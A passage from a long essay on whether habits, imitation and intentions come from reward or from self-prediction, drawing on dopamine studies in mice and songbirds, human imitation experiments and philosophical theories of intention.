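The 5 is an arbitrary number that sets how much more likely he is to act on a stronger drive than a weaker one. Suppose walking past the bakery has a value of 0.5, because it saves him a few minutes, and a habit strength of 0. If only value influences him (w = 0), he will stop at the bakery about one morning in eight. If value and habit influence him equally, he will stop about four mornings in five, even though the buns are inedible and he would be better off walking on.

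In the model, the weight also shifts toward habit when one action has become much more habitual than the others, and toward value when the choice makes a larger difference to reward. If the buns started making the man ill, for example, value would have more influence over what he did.

### How a habit learns from what an animal wanted

Miller and Ludvig's chapter reports a simulation that follows this process for longer. An artificial agent chooses between actions A and B. For the first 1,000 trials, A brings a reward half the time and B never does. Then the researchers swap the reward rates. The part of the agent that tracks reward soon learns that B is better, but the habit favours A until the agent has been choosing B consistently for a long time.

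In this model, the habit system learns from all of the agent's actions, including those it didn't cause. An action can therefore start as a way of getting something and become a habit through repetition. Miller and colleagues describe this as the goal-directed system passing the behaviour on to the habit system.

*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) builds the same idea into a model of the brain called DopAct. One part of the model computes how much reward the animal should aim for, given what is available and what its body needs. Another part, the goal-directed system, learns how much reward each action brings. The habit system learns which actions the animal usually takes in each situation, so it comes to mimic the goal-directed system's choices.

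DopAct combines the two systems with Bayes' theorem. For an action a, a situation s and a desired reward R,

P(a | R, s) ∝ P(R | a, s) × P(a | s)

The goal-directed system supplies the first term on the right, the probability of getting the desired reward if the animal takes the action. The habit system supplies the second, which is how probable the action is in that situation before the animal considers any reward. The more certain a system's estimate is, the more it influences the choice.

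A rat that has just eaten its fill can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The goal-directed system's output is 0 presses a minute because the rat wants no more food, and the habit system's prediction is 10. The goal-directed system has a variance of 4, which measures its uncertainty. Early in training, the habit system might have a variance of 16, and the model's compromise is then 2 presses a minute. After long practice, the habit system's variance might have fallen to 1, and the compromise is 8. The well-fed rat now presses four times as often because the habit system's prediction, though still 10, has less uncertainty.

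Bogacz took from active inference the idea that actions can reduce prediction errors, but he kept desire in his model. The desired reward depends on what the animal's body needs, and it falls to zero when the animal isn't hungry. The model adds a second influence on behaviour, a prediction of the animal's own action that doesn't depend on the animal's current needs.

The model also predicts that some dopamine neurons will respond to unexpected rewards, as in the monkey experiments. Others should respond when an animal does something it doesn't usually do in that situation, whether or not the action brings a reward.

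### Dopamine when a mouse turns

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this second kind of signal in mice. A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard half a second of overlapping tones. It had to learn to go to one side port for a drop of water if most of the tones were low, and to the other if most were high.

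The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. In the ventral striatum of seven mice, dopamine rose when water arrived and dipped when the mouse got none, as a reward prediction error should. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine hardly responded to water in the ten mice recorded. It rose when the mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain, even when the mouse was exploring an open space with no task.

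A signal that follows movement need not have anything to do with prediction, so the researchers checked whether it changed with how predictable the movement was:

- As the mice learned the task, the response to turning got smaller. Changes in speed and angle explained much less of the decline than practice did.
- The response was smaller if the mouse had made the same turn to the same sound the last time it heard it.
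- After 150 trials in one session, the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. The turn it called for was the same, but six mice now showed a larger response when they made it.
- An unexpectedly large drink, three times the usual size, made no significant difference to the response, and neither did a missing one. Both changed dopamine in the ventral striatum.

The response fell as the turn became predictable and rose when an unfamiliar sound made the turn unpredictable again, but it didn't depend on how much water the turn brought. An action prediction error should show this pattern.

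Greenstreet and colleagues also produced the signal artificially, because the recordings don't show whether it teaches the mice anything. They used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain while the mouse was in the central port and the sound indicated a turn to the opposite side. Over a session the mice became more likely to choose that opposite side. The effect appeared in ten mice with weaker light (p = 0.018) and in seven with stronger light (p < 0.001). The bias built up gradually, as it should if the mice were learning, and the light didn't make them turn that way during the trials in which it was on.

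The same stimulation in the ventral striatum had no effect on these choices. When the mice chose freely between ports, without sounds to guide them, only stimulation in the ventral striatum drew them towards the port where they received it. Mice also showed no liking for places where they had received stimulation in the tail, so its effect on their choices is hard to explain as simple reward.

The natural signal seemed to work in the same way. After a larger response in the tail, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice, and its next path to the port was more similar. But the result for repeated choices is a correlation from only four mice, so it is weaker evidence than the stimulation result.

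The researchers also destroyed the tail of the striatum in 11 mice before training. These mice learned more slowly than 10 controls and never performed as well. Mice that had lost only the dopamine neurons leading to that region had similar trouble. The researchers knew which group each mouse was in, but the mice chose ports in an automated box, which would have limited bias.

### What "value-free" means

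"Value-free" describes only the teaching signal in this experiment, which did not vary with the size of the reward or the value the mouse expected from the turn. The resulting behaviour can still be related to value. Greenstreet and colleagues say that the mice strengthened these associations by repeating actions they had first taken to get water, and that the associations can therefore serve as a record of what has been worth doing in the long run.

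In their computer model, a simulated mouse needed reward prediction errors to learn the task. With only action prediction errors, it began by turning left and right at random and learned to keep doing so. With only reward prediction errors it learned the task, and with both it learned faster. Results from real mice fit this account. Switching off neurons in the tail hardly changed the mice's choices early in training, and had consistent effects only once they were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

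It is less certain that the signal produces habits in the sense of Adams's experiment. Greenstreet and colleagues changed the amount of water to see whether dopamine would change, which is a different test from making the water unattractive and seeing whether the mice still go and get it. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the research, describes the signal in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns* as a mechanism "that we think is responsible for habits". Technology Networks' *Why do we keep doing things that don't feel rewarding* reports that his team has gone on to test whether disrupting the signal stops habits from forming.

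### Threats, routines and other readings

Other researchers have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats, such as a loud noise or a puff of air. They suggest that it measures how far a threat differs from what the animal expected. Greenstreet and colleagues found responses to threats in the same mice that had shown action prediction errors, so both accounts may be right. Separate sets of dopamine neurons in the region may carry the two signals.

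*Competing valence-related roles of dopamine in the tail of the striatum*, a preprint, studies the region in terms of good and bad outcomes. Mice were given a smell that predicted either a puff of air or some water. At first they blinked in anticipation, but later they blinked less and began to lick. The mice had to learn what the smell predicted, not choose which way to turn, so the results don't directly contradict the findings about turning. They do make it unlikely that one simple label will cover everything this region does.

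For a thesis, Collingwood fitted five models to Greenstreet and colleagues' dopamine recordings and found that action prediction errors described them better than reward prediction errors did. The thesis isn't entirely independent support for the theory, because Bogacz supervised it.

More recently, *Optimal composition of multiple value functions allows efficient, safe and stable dopamine-mediated learning* suggests that the brain seeks reward but incurs a penalty whenever it departs from its default behaviour. In simulations, this penalty accounts for both threat signals and action prediction errors. *Entropy regularised reinforcement learning reconciles aversive and action prediction errors* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) also argues that one theory can explain both.

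If departing from a routine carries a penalty, a reward theorist could say that the man stops at the bakery to avoid that penalty. The reward theory would then cover habits, but the penalty would exist only because he usually stops. This is very close to saying that he stops because he is used to it, and someone who observed only his choices might not be able to tell which description is correct.

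### From a predicted turn to a self-image

These experiments partly support Sotala's view. Habit strength changes to fit what the animal does, much as the detective's list changes to fit what the shopper buys, so it has the direction of fit of a belief. In the models, it also helps to cause the next action. If brains work like this, some predictions lead to action fairly directly, and it would be misleading to say that the man stops at the bakery because he wants to. Humeans can accept this, since their theory covers only what people do for reasons.

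Byrnes can reply that reward led to the action in the first place, and in these experiments it did. But under the habit rule, every repetition strengthens the habit, whatever caused it. A child whose parents make her hang up her coat every evening would acquire the habit even if she gained nothing from it, although in practice she would probably also be avoiding a scolding.

But predicting a movement from a situation requires no idea of oneself as a person. A mouse needs only a link between a sound and a turn. In another model that Miller and Ludvig's chapter describes, an agent in a maze acquires habits by "observing" its own behaviour. It records only which place it usually moves to from each other place, not whether it is lazy, reliable or bad at conversation.

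Contradictory information should also affect a habit and a self-image differently. Amitai Shenhav explains in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) that if habits are value-free, people can't change them just by learning that the outcome has a different value, and have to relearn the behaviour. By the same reasoning, the woman with the tax forms would weaken her habit of putting them in the drawer only by doing something else with them, not by being told that she is organised. If a new self-description changes what people do before they have practised the new behaviour, habit strength can't explain the change.

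Moving to an unfamiliar situation should also separate the two. When white noise replaced the familiar sound, the mice made more mistakes, and the signal responded to the usual turn as if it were unexpected, so their prediction was tied to the old sound. If the woman's delays are a habit, they should shrink when she moves to a new flat and the tax office replaces the paper forms with a website, because the table and drawer that set them off will be gone. If she delays because she thinks of herself as lazy, she will still think so after the move, and she should leave the website unopened until Thursday night. A dislike of tax returns would also persist, so researchers would have to measure how unpleasant she finds them before and after the move.

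## Whether people imitate because they want to

On the repetition theory, a person's habits come from her own past actions. People also do many things because they have seen others do them. Byrnes's dispute with Sotala began when Byrnes claimed that people copy each other because they want to.

Byrnes is largely right about deliberate copying, such as taking up a friend's hobby. But his argument relies on the difference between seeing a movement and making it, and wanting to make a movement doesn't explain how the brain gets from one to the other. It seems to do this partly by learning direct links between the sight of a movement and the movement itself, and these links can produce small amounts of copying that nobody wants.

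### From watching to doing

Byrnes gives a longer version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 2*, a post mainly about future AI. It has five steps:

1. Someone who watches another person learns to predict sights and sounds.
2. To act, she has to send commands to her own muscles.
3. There is no straightforward way to convert a predicted sight or sound into a muscle command.
4. People copy selectively. They become more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.
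5. So people copy because they want to, and this wanting always comes, in the end, from reward.

A pretrained language model learns to output the same letters it observes in training, which Byrnes calls a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour. A film of somebody dancing, however, contains no muscle commands for the viewer to copy.

In his other example, a man called Ahmed stands in a queue and gets an ice cream. Anyone watching learns that they could get one by queuing too. This information gives them a reason to join the queue only if they already like ice cream. Byrnes compares it to watching water go over a waterfall, which doesn't make anyone want to jump off a cliff.

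However, Byrnes is describing how Ahmed looks to a person with no innate social drives. He thinks most people are motivated to fit in, so watching others also changes what they want, at least slightly. Seeing Ahmed might make them feel sorry for him, or decide that the ice cream window is for losers.

The argument also doesn't establish that desire turns what people see into movement. The need for muscle commands shows only that something must. A girl may desperately want to skateboard like her brother and still have no idea which muscles to tense. Something other than desire has to convert what she sees into movement, and once her brain can do that, it might sometimes do it when she doesn't want to copy anyone. The skateboarding example shows that desires affect how much people copy, but that would also be true if people had a weak tendency to copy everybody and suppressed it around those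 they despise.

### What "wanting to imitate" could mean

In the comments under the post, Byrnes distinguishes two reasons for imitating someone. The first is that imitation helps a person get something she already wants. For example, a person who wants an apple sees someone take one from a cabinet and goes to the same cabinet. The second is that she comes to want something because people she admires do it. For example, when the cool children at school start skateboarding, a child who admires them begins to find skateboarding attractive. Byrnes attributes this new desire to innate social instincts (his proposed Approval Reward would be one source).

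Someone could also want to match another person for the sake of matching. A woman who practises a politician's voice alone in her car may want only to get it right.

We should expect these three people to stop copying for different reasons. The first will leave the cabinet alone if she is full or sees an apple on the table. The boy may lose interest in skateboarding if he stops admiring the skaters. The mimic should keep going until her impression sounds right, whatever she thinks of the politician.

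Suppose a man on a train scratches his chin because the woman opposite has just scratched hers. He has no itch, he doesn't admire her, and he would be embarrassed to learn that he had copied her. None of the three kinds of wanting seems to apply. Byrnes allows that the motivation can be unconscious and indirect, so he could say that the man wants to copy her without knowing it. But if the scratch is the only evidence for this desire, "he wants to" just means that past reward somehow caused his behaviour, which doesn't explain why he scratched his chin at that moment.

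### How a baby might learn to copy a face

To imitate an action, a person has to turn what they see into a movement of their own. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. It is especially hard for faces, because a baby can see her father's mouth open but can only feel her own.

In *Homo imitans?*, Heyes (2016) defends the theory that babies solve this problem by association. A baby's brain links the sight of an action to the command for it if she is more likely to see the action when she performs it than when she doesn't. For example, a link can form if her father opens his mouth just after 60% of her own mouth openings but at only 10% of other moments (these numbers are invented). If he opened his mouth at 60% of moments whatever she did, no link should form, even though she would often see and do the same thing by coincidence.

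Adults who copy babies provide this kind of experience, as do mirrors and games in which everyone makes the same movement together. Heyes argues that associations depend on context, so when babies open their mouths while looking at toys, this should make the link depend more on seeing a face rather than weaken it. Her theory therefore predicts that an open mouth will prompt copying more strongly when it is part of a face.

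The baby doesn't need a reward for opening her mouth, and ordinary reinforcement would have trouble explaining how she learns to copy in general. *Social learning through associative processes* points out that an animal taught by rewards to respond to others' behaviour would have to learn to imitate each behaviour separately. But it also notes that company can itself be rewarding, so reward may play a larger part in social learning than the presence or absence of food suggests.

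The evidence is poor for the main rival to Heyes's theory, which is that babies are born with a mechanism for comparing their own actions with other people's. If the rival theory were true, it would be worse for Byrnes, because the conversion would be available from birth. Heyes describes a review of experiments on newborns that found a reliable effect only for sticking out the tongue, and even that may not be true imitation. For most other gestures, more published experiments had failed to find imitation than had found it.

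Heyes also cites an experiment in which adults repeatedly tried to copy a facial expression. Those who could see their own attempts improved steadily, while those who couldn't didn't improve at all. If people had a mechanism for comparing the face they see with the face they feel, the second group should have improved too. This suggests that seeing an expression activates a muscle command without anything checking whether the two match.

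If Heyes is right, an adult's brain has a fairly direct way to convert what it sees into movement, at least for familiar movements. But she thinks there is no convincing evidence that anyone can copy a basic movement they have never made. People can copy familiar movements in a new order, such as touching the thumb to each finger in an unfamiliar sequence. A beginner on a skateboard may need movements she has never made, and will have to find them by falling off and trying again. She probably wouldn't persist unless she wanted to skateboard.

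### Training people to do the opposite

If experience builds the links between seeing and doing, the right experience should reverse them. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* describes a 2007 experiment by Catmur, Walsh and Heyes that tested this. They trained people to move their index finger while watching a little finger move, and vice versa. Afterwards, people's motor systems responded more strongly when they saw the opposite movement than when they saw the matching one.

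*Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation* used similar training, with 840 trials in a single session. Before the training and again 24 hours after it, the researchers applied magnetic pulses to participants' brains while finger movements appeared on a screen. A pulse can make a finger muscle twitch, and a larger twitch means the muscle was more ready to move.

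Byrnes could say that reward helped to build these new links, since participants in the follow-up earned an extra 50p for every block of trials in which they were fast and made no more than four errors. But that doesn't explain why anyone would want to ready the wrong finger when merely watching a hand. The stronger reply is that readying a muscle isn't the same as moving it, so the experiments show only a tendency to act.

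People do sometimes act on the tendency to imitate. Heyes says that adults can imitate without intending to, even when this interferes with what they are trying to do. For example, someone told to lift her index finger might hesitate, or lift the wrong finger, because she sees a little finger rise. This is a better conflict test than the smoker's relapse because, unlike the smoker, she has no craving to do what she does, and copying makes her worse at a task she wants to do well. It is good evidence that wanting to copy isn't the only reason people do it, although the effect is small and brief.

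Heyes can also explain why people don't copy everyone they see. She thinks that seeing a familiar action produces a possibly unconscious urge to perform it, and that people then act on the urge or suppress it depending on what they expect to happen. Even quail copy selectively. In one experiment, quail watched another bird peck a pedal or step on it, and copied the bird's method only if they had seen the bird get food.

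On this account, someone who despises a skateboarder can refuse to copy him even though watching him activates some of the same movements in her. Her desires control whether she copies him, but they don't cause every tendency to copy. Byrnes could call the urge a desire, but it isn't aimed at any outcome, and she may have it when she would rather not. The urge better fits the old idea that thinking of a movement prompts a person to make it.

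### Copying steps that do nothing

Children sometimes copy actions that are plainly useless. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box. The box had a bolt across the top and food in a tube behind a door (New York Times, 2005). When the box was opaque, both species often copied everything the demonstrator did. When it was transparent, they could see that some steps did nothing. The chimpanzees skipped those steps, but the children still performed them.

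In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) investigated why children copy unnecessary actions. They first trained 63 children, aged three to five, to spot such actions. For example, an experimenter would tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid to get a toy dinosaur, and praise the child for saying that the feather was silly. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again using an unnecessary step, told the child to get the turtle out however they wanted, and left the room.

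A comparison group of 62 children hadn't watched him, and most of them ignored the useless mechanism. For the children who had watched, the odds of using it were 147 times higher on one object, about 22 times higher on another and 5 times higher on a third. (The odds are the number of children who used it divided by the number who didn't.) Children who had been good at spotting silly actions in training copied just as much as the others.

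The children might have been trying to please the experimenter, so he told them the study was over. He pretended to be in a hurry and asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Children still used the useless mechanisms. They did so less often on one object, though still well above the comparison group's rate, and there was no significant drop on the other two. In another experiment, he warned 29 children that he might do something silly and told them to leave it out, but this made no significant difference.

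Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically assume an adult's deliberate actions are necessary, even when they can see otherwise. If so, the children copied because they wanted the turtle and falsely believed they needed those actions to get it. This is the same kind of copying as going to the cabinet for an apple, and it fits Byrnes's account well.

Two further results in *The hidden structure of overimitation* support this reading. Some children saw the experimenter turn a cage by an awkward handle, and 78% of those who copied the useless turn did it in an easier way, so they evidently weren't trying to match him exactly. Children also copied less when the useless step was on an object that didn't touch the one with the turtle in it, as if they understood that the step couldn't help.

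The second result is fairly weak, because it comes from one object and 29 children (p = 0.04). The failures to find a decline are not conclusive either. On one object, the test statistic for the decline was 3.3, below the 3.84 needed for significance, so the hurry may have had an effect that a larger experiment would have detected.

False beliefs about boxes explain even less of what adults do. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor approached, a researcher posing as another visitor opened the box with some unnecessary steps. Most of the children and adults who watched copied every unnecessary step, although they didn't know they were in an experiment. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that people copy more useless steps as they get older.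 Adults should understand boxes better than preschoolers, so they should copy fewer useless steps if misunderstanding the box were the only cause.

Adults may instead assume there is a proper way to open the box. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) discuss an explanation of this kind, in which the imitator thinks everyone ought to perform the steps. An adult who copies the steps because they want to do things properly is also acting on a desire, though not a desire for the prize.

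Upbringing seems to matter as well. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reports that Aka forager children copied useless steps far less than the children of Ngandu farmers. But in other experiments, San and Aboriginal Australian children copied such steps as often as preschoolers in Brisbane, so foraging alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Copying someone who behaves badly

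Byrnes's claim that people avoid copying those they despise is also testable. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, showed 89 preschool children a person either treating somebody badly or helping the victim. They then tested whether the children would copy this person's unnecessary actions. At first the children copied the wrongdoer as much as the helper. They favoured the helper only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task.

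This makes sense if the children wanted to complete the task. A nasty person's method is still useful to someone who knows no other, and disapproval can affect the choice only when there is an alternative. The initial copying could also have been automatic. Either way, copying doesn't require admiration. The skateboarding example is different because the boy doesn't need skateboarding to get anything else he wants, so his opinion of the skaters matters much more.

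### When another person's choice works like a reward

If people want things because others choose them, seeing a choice should have some of the effects of a reward. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*. In two experiments, 24 and 44 participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, one of which won points more often. On some turns they saw which symbol another player chose, but not whether it won, and had to select the same one before continuing. The other player was really a computer, which chose the better symbol 80% of the time in its "skilled" version and 20% of the time in its "unskilled" version.

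The researchers compared several explanations of how the other player influenced people. People might lean towards the other player's last choice for a moment, or work out what the other player valued. They might also treat the choice itself as a win. Using V for the value that a participant gives to the symbol she saw the other player choose, the last explanation says that

V ← V + α(1 − V)

This is the rule for learning from reward, with 1 in place of the reward. Suppose V is 0.2 and the learning rate α is 0.3. Seeing the other player choose the symbol once raises V to 0.44, and seeing the same choice again raises V to about 0.61, although the participant still hasn't seen the symbol win anything.

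This rule best described people who watched the skilled player. His influence lasted over several of their own choices, which a momentary leaning couldn't explain. People who watched the unskilled player mostly behaved as though they were ignoring him. They couldn't see whether his choices won, but they could notice how often those choices conflicted with what they had learned themselves. The rule also best described the data from a third experiment with 302 people. In all three experiments, people gave more weight to their own wins and losses than to the other player's choices.

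The result seems to directly support Byrnes, since another person's act appears to increase how much people value something. But participants had to select the other player's symbol themselves, so they might have been forming a habit, because the rule for habit strength adds α(1 − H) to H when somebody performs an action. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the result, because participants also had to select the unskilled player's symbols, which influenced them less.

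Najar and colleagues accept that in a task with only one step, they can't tell whether another person's choice adds a reward, raises the value of an action or only makes the action more likely. The term "pseudo-reward" is therefore not evidence that anyone came to like a symbol. Participants also wanted points, and a skilled player's choices were evidence about where to find them, so they could have copied those choices just to earn points. They also didn't see the other player's hand move, so the experiment can't show how the brain turns a movement it sees into one it makes.

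### A finch that practises alone

Birds are the best example of animals that seem to want to match another for the sake of matching. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises until he can produce a good copy, even though he doesn't get food for singing the right notes.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues made adult finches think they had sung badly. While a bird sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over one of his syllables, a little under half the times he sang it. The researchers recorded 125 neurons in 26 birds, in a region with many dopamine neurons, and 17 of them responded to these errors. On average, the firing of those 17 fell by 75% after a distorted syllable and rose by 77% when the distortion could have come but didn't.

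The size of the rise in firing depended on what the bird expected. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Hearing the first syllable undistorted was more surprising, and firing rose by 67%, compared with 22% for the second. A reward prediction error would show the same pattern.

When the birds listened to recordings of their own songs without singing, these neurons responded no differently to distorted and undistorted versions. The distortion affected the neurons only when it seemed to be part of the bird's own singing, which suggests that the birds didn't simply dislike the noise.

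Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young finches that were still learning to sing. They tracked 25 syllables and compared each attempt with the syllable the bird would sing as an adult. Dopamine in a brain region involved in singing rose when an attempt was closer to the adult version than the average of the previous 11, and fell when it was further away. Over the next few hundred attempts, the song tended to change in the direction that had come with more dopamine.

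They mainly compared the bird's attempts with his own adult song, not his tutor's. But when a bird was adding an element of his tutor's song, dopamine was higher on the attempts that included it. Other experiments suggest that dopamine helps cause this learning. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young birds copy their tutor's song less well when researchers deplete dopamine in the same region.

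The young birds in Kasdin and colleagues' experiment lived apart from their parents from the age of about 47 days, so they weren't singing for their tutor's approval. They could also learn his song without solving the correspondence problem, which here means working out which muscle commands produced it. A finch can try something, compare the sound with the song he remembers, and become more likely to repeat the attempts that came closer. This works because he can hear himself. Adults who couldn't see their own faces didn't get better at copying expressions, possibly because they lacked similar feedback.

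So Byrnes is right that an animal can copy by means of reward, but what the finch finds rewarding depends on what he has observed. Triesch (2013), in *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding*, suggests how this might work more generally. A learner watches a tutor and builds a model of the sights or sounds the tutor's behaviour produces. When the learner acts, it gets an internal reward if its behaviour fits that model. *Correctness is its own reward* similarly treats song learning as a case where the animal must build its own standard of success.

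The finch's memory of the song therefore changes its direction of fit. His memory should change to match the song while he listens to his tutor, but once he starts practising, he should change his own song to match the memory. He would never learn if he revised the memory to fit his early attempts, so the stored observation now works something like a desire. People may learn some skills in a similar way, but finches have brain regions specialised for song, so these experiments can't show how much of human imitation works like this.

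### Copying first and wanting later

Byrnes explains imitation as a result of desire, but imitation might also produce desires. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* suggested that children's early imitation partly shapes their later drives, so some social drives might come from culture. The commenter compared this with learning that objects still exist when out of sight, which children might absorb because the adults around them take it for granted.

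Byrnes was sceptical, partly because baby chicks in one study behaved as though they understood this without any such experience. He also replied that people in every culture know they could be unkind or dishonest, so they can't be absorbing kindness as the only possibility. They choose it according to what they want. That is a good objection to the comparison, but it doesn't explain where the desire to be kind came from. The commenter conceded most of the general point but still thought that early imitation might affect how social drives develop.

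An experiment in *Cultural Incentive Learning* gives this suggestion some support. Children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children did to earn them. After that, receiving discs for correct answers did improve their performance. *Cultural Incentive Learning* proposes that the children inferred that their peers wanted the discs and copied that desire.

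If this is right, a child works for the disc because she wants it, and she wants it because she has imitated someone. Byrnes can accept this, since his skateboarder also picks up a desire from the people he admires. But it means that "she imitates because she wants to" can reverse cause and effect.

*On the origin of the reward function* considers why children imitated an attack in an experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura. The children watched a person attack a doll, and nobody rewarded or punished the attacker. They were later more likely to attack the doll than children who had not watched anyone. They might have been copying automatically, or watching the attack might have made it seem appealing and so given them the desire to attack the doll.

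### Whether there are only two options

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a post about artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that an AI can achieve impressive things only by looking for actions that achieve its goals or by learning to imitate people. He adds that "true" imitative learning, in which a prediction turns directly into an action, is impossible in humans and animals.

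A commenter doubted that these were the only two options. People constantly learn from surprises, for example, which seems to be neither imitation nor a search for good consequences. Byrnes replied that such learning changes people's beliefs, whereas he was talking about how they choose what to do.

That answers the commenter's example, but habits are a better example. A mouse that turns left because it has usually turned left after a certain sound isn't imitating anyone, and if the turn is a true habit, the mouse isn't choosing it for its consequences either. The woman who lifts the wrong finger because she saw someone else's finger rise is imitating, but she isn't choosing the movement for its consequences. Byrnes could fairly reply that his claim was about impressive achievements, such as founding a company or inventing a science, and that lifting the wrong finger isn't one. But much of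 what self-predictions might explain, such as leaving a tax return until Thursday, isn't an achievement either.

He is also right that people don't imitate in the way a pretrained language model does. The model can produce a sentence because it has observed similar ones, even if it has never tried to write one before. On Heyes's theory, seeing a movement can prompt a person to make it only if she has made it before, and even then she can often stop herself.

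Her theory is also about movements, and a link between seeing a hand move and moving one's own can't by itself make someone act like a lazy person or a reliable one. Suppose a woman shares an office for a year with a man she can't stand. A learned link could plausibly explain why she picks up his way of drumming on the desk, but not why she also starts putting off her work as he does. She may have found delay pleasant, or come to think of herself as someone who puts things off.

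## Intentions as predictions that make themselves true

People may pick up a colleague's habit of putting things off without ever deciding to, but they do decide much of what they do, such as what to have for lunch or whether to go out tonight. Some philosophers think that when people decide to do something, they are at least partly predicting that they will do it, even though deciding looks like the clearest case of acting on a desire. This view, called cognitivism about intention, holds that intending to do something is, or includes, believing that one will do it.

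If the strongest form of this view is right, every deliberate act comes from a self-prediction, and the effect Sotala describes is part of ordinary decision-making. David Velleman has developed a detailed theory of this kind, in which an expectation helps cause the act it predicts, but only together with a desire. A more recent theory tries to do without the desire, but mostly moves it to a less obvious part of the theory.

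### Why an intention looks like a belief

People usually know what they are doing, and what they are about to do, without observing themselves. A man walking to the post office doesn't work out where he is going from the direction of his feet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on intention explains why this matters to cognitivists. If acting for a reason always involves such knowledge, and knowledge involves belief, then a belief about one's own action could be the common element in planning to do something tomorrow and doing something on purpose today.

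The way people announce their intentions also suggests that they believe they will carry them out. A diner who tells the waiter "I'll have the salad" words her order like a forecast, and the waiter can rely on it as one, but she is also deciding what she will eat. The philosopher Paul Grice imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may not be there because he might be in prison by then. His baffled friend complains that he should have said he intended to go *if* he wasn't in prison.

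Cognitivism could also explain why intentions have to be consistent when desires don't. A person can rationally want to spend Saturday in Leeds and also want to spend it in Cardiff, but can't rationally intend both while knowing that they can't do both. If intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, a person who intends both has contradictory beliefs.

Levy (2018), in *Why Cognitivism?*, finds the argument from language weak. An unprepared student says "I'm going to pass the exam" to keep his spirits up, and a five-year-old says "I'm going to be prime minister", but nobody concludes that hoping or wishing includes believing. Levy suggests that someone who says "I'm going to get up" may be expressing an intention, much as a groan expresses pain, without stating a fact about the future. Even if it is a statement, listeners may assume that the speaker believes it only because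 they assume this of most statements.

The argument from consistency is better because it concerns what people can sensibly intend rather than how they talk. But Michael Bratman, who thinks intentions are a distinct kind of mental state whose function is to help people plan, offers a rival explanation here too. He argues that consistent plans are more likely to get people what they want. In the lecture notes *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) doubts that Bratman can explain why intentions must be consistent, or how they help people coordinate, if people can intend things without expecting to do them.

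### A belief that only keeps up

Gilbert Harman argued in 1976 that intending to do something entails believing that one will do it. He thought this belief distinguished intentions from hopes and wishes. A woman who intends to walk home believes that she will, but she may wish to learn Portuguese one day without believing that she will.

This claim is too weak to show that self-predictions cause anything. Suppose the woman walks because she wants fresh air, and her belief that she will walk comes from noticing how strong that desire is. She satisfies Harman's condition, but she would have walked without the belief. Her belief is accurate but doesn't cause the walk, just as the allergic man's forecast doesn't cause his sneeze. The Stanford entry raises this objection to theories on which the belief rests on a desire that already motivates the action. Harman later proposed that an intention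 is a belief with the power to guide and motivate action through practical thought. This gives the belief a causal role but doesn't explain where a belief gets such a power.

Velleman's theory does try to explain it. In 1989 he defined an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation that a person forms because they want it to come true, and that represents itself as both self-fulfilling and motivated by that desire. On his view, the woman thinks, in effect, "I'll walk home, partly because I now expect to, and I expect to because I want to."

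### How an expectation could carry itself out

Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, claims that a motive towards understanding themselves generally guides people's behaviour. One of his examples is a person who is interested in jazz and goes to nightclubs. The theory explains her evening roughly as follows:

1. She wants to understand what she is doing. She would be uneasy if she found herself on a bus with no idea why.
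2. She knows that she likes jazz and that she is free tonight, so going to a club would make sense to her.
3. She forms the expectation that she will go.
4. If she stayed at home, she would have been wrong about herself and would need some other account of what she was up to. If she goes, she already understands what she is doing.
5. Her desire to understand herself therefore adds to her desire to hear the music, and she goes.

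Her interest in jazz attracts her to the club, as it would on any theory. It would also explain her going, and Velleman thinks this is what makes it a *reason* for going. In his view, to act for a reason is to do what would make sense.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the music gives going out a pull of 5 and tiredness gives staying at home a pull of 6. The desire for self-understanding adds 2 to whichever option she expects to choose. Going then wins by 7 to 6 if she expects to go, and staying wins by 8 to 5 if she expects to stay. Either expectation would come true, so her expectation determines what she does. But if she were exhausted and staying had a pull of 9, staying would win by 9 to 7 even if she expected to go, and her expectation would be false.

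In this example, an expectation can decide what the person does only when the two pulls differ by less than 2. How much of human behaviour the theory explains depends on how strong people's desire for self-understanding is compared with their other desires. Velleman needs it to be strong, since he thinks it is at work whenever people act for reasons. Someone could accept his mechanism but think it does little more than break ties.

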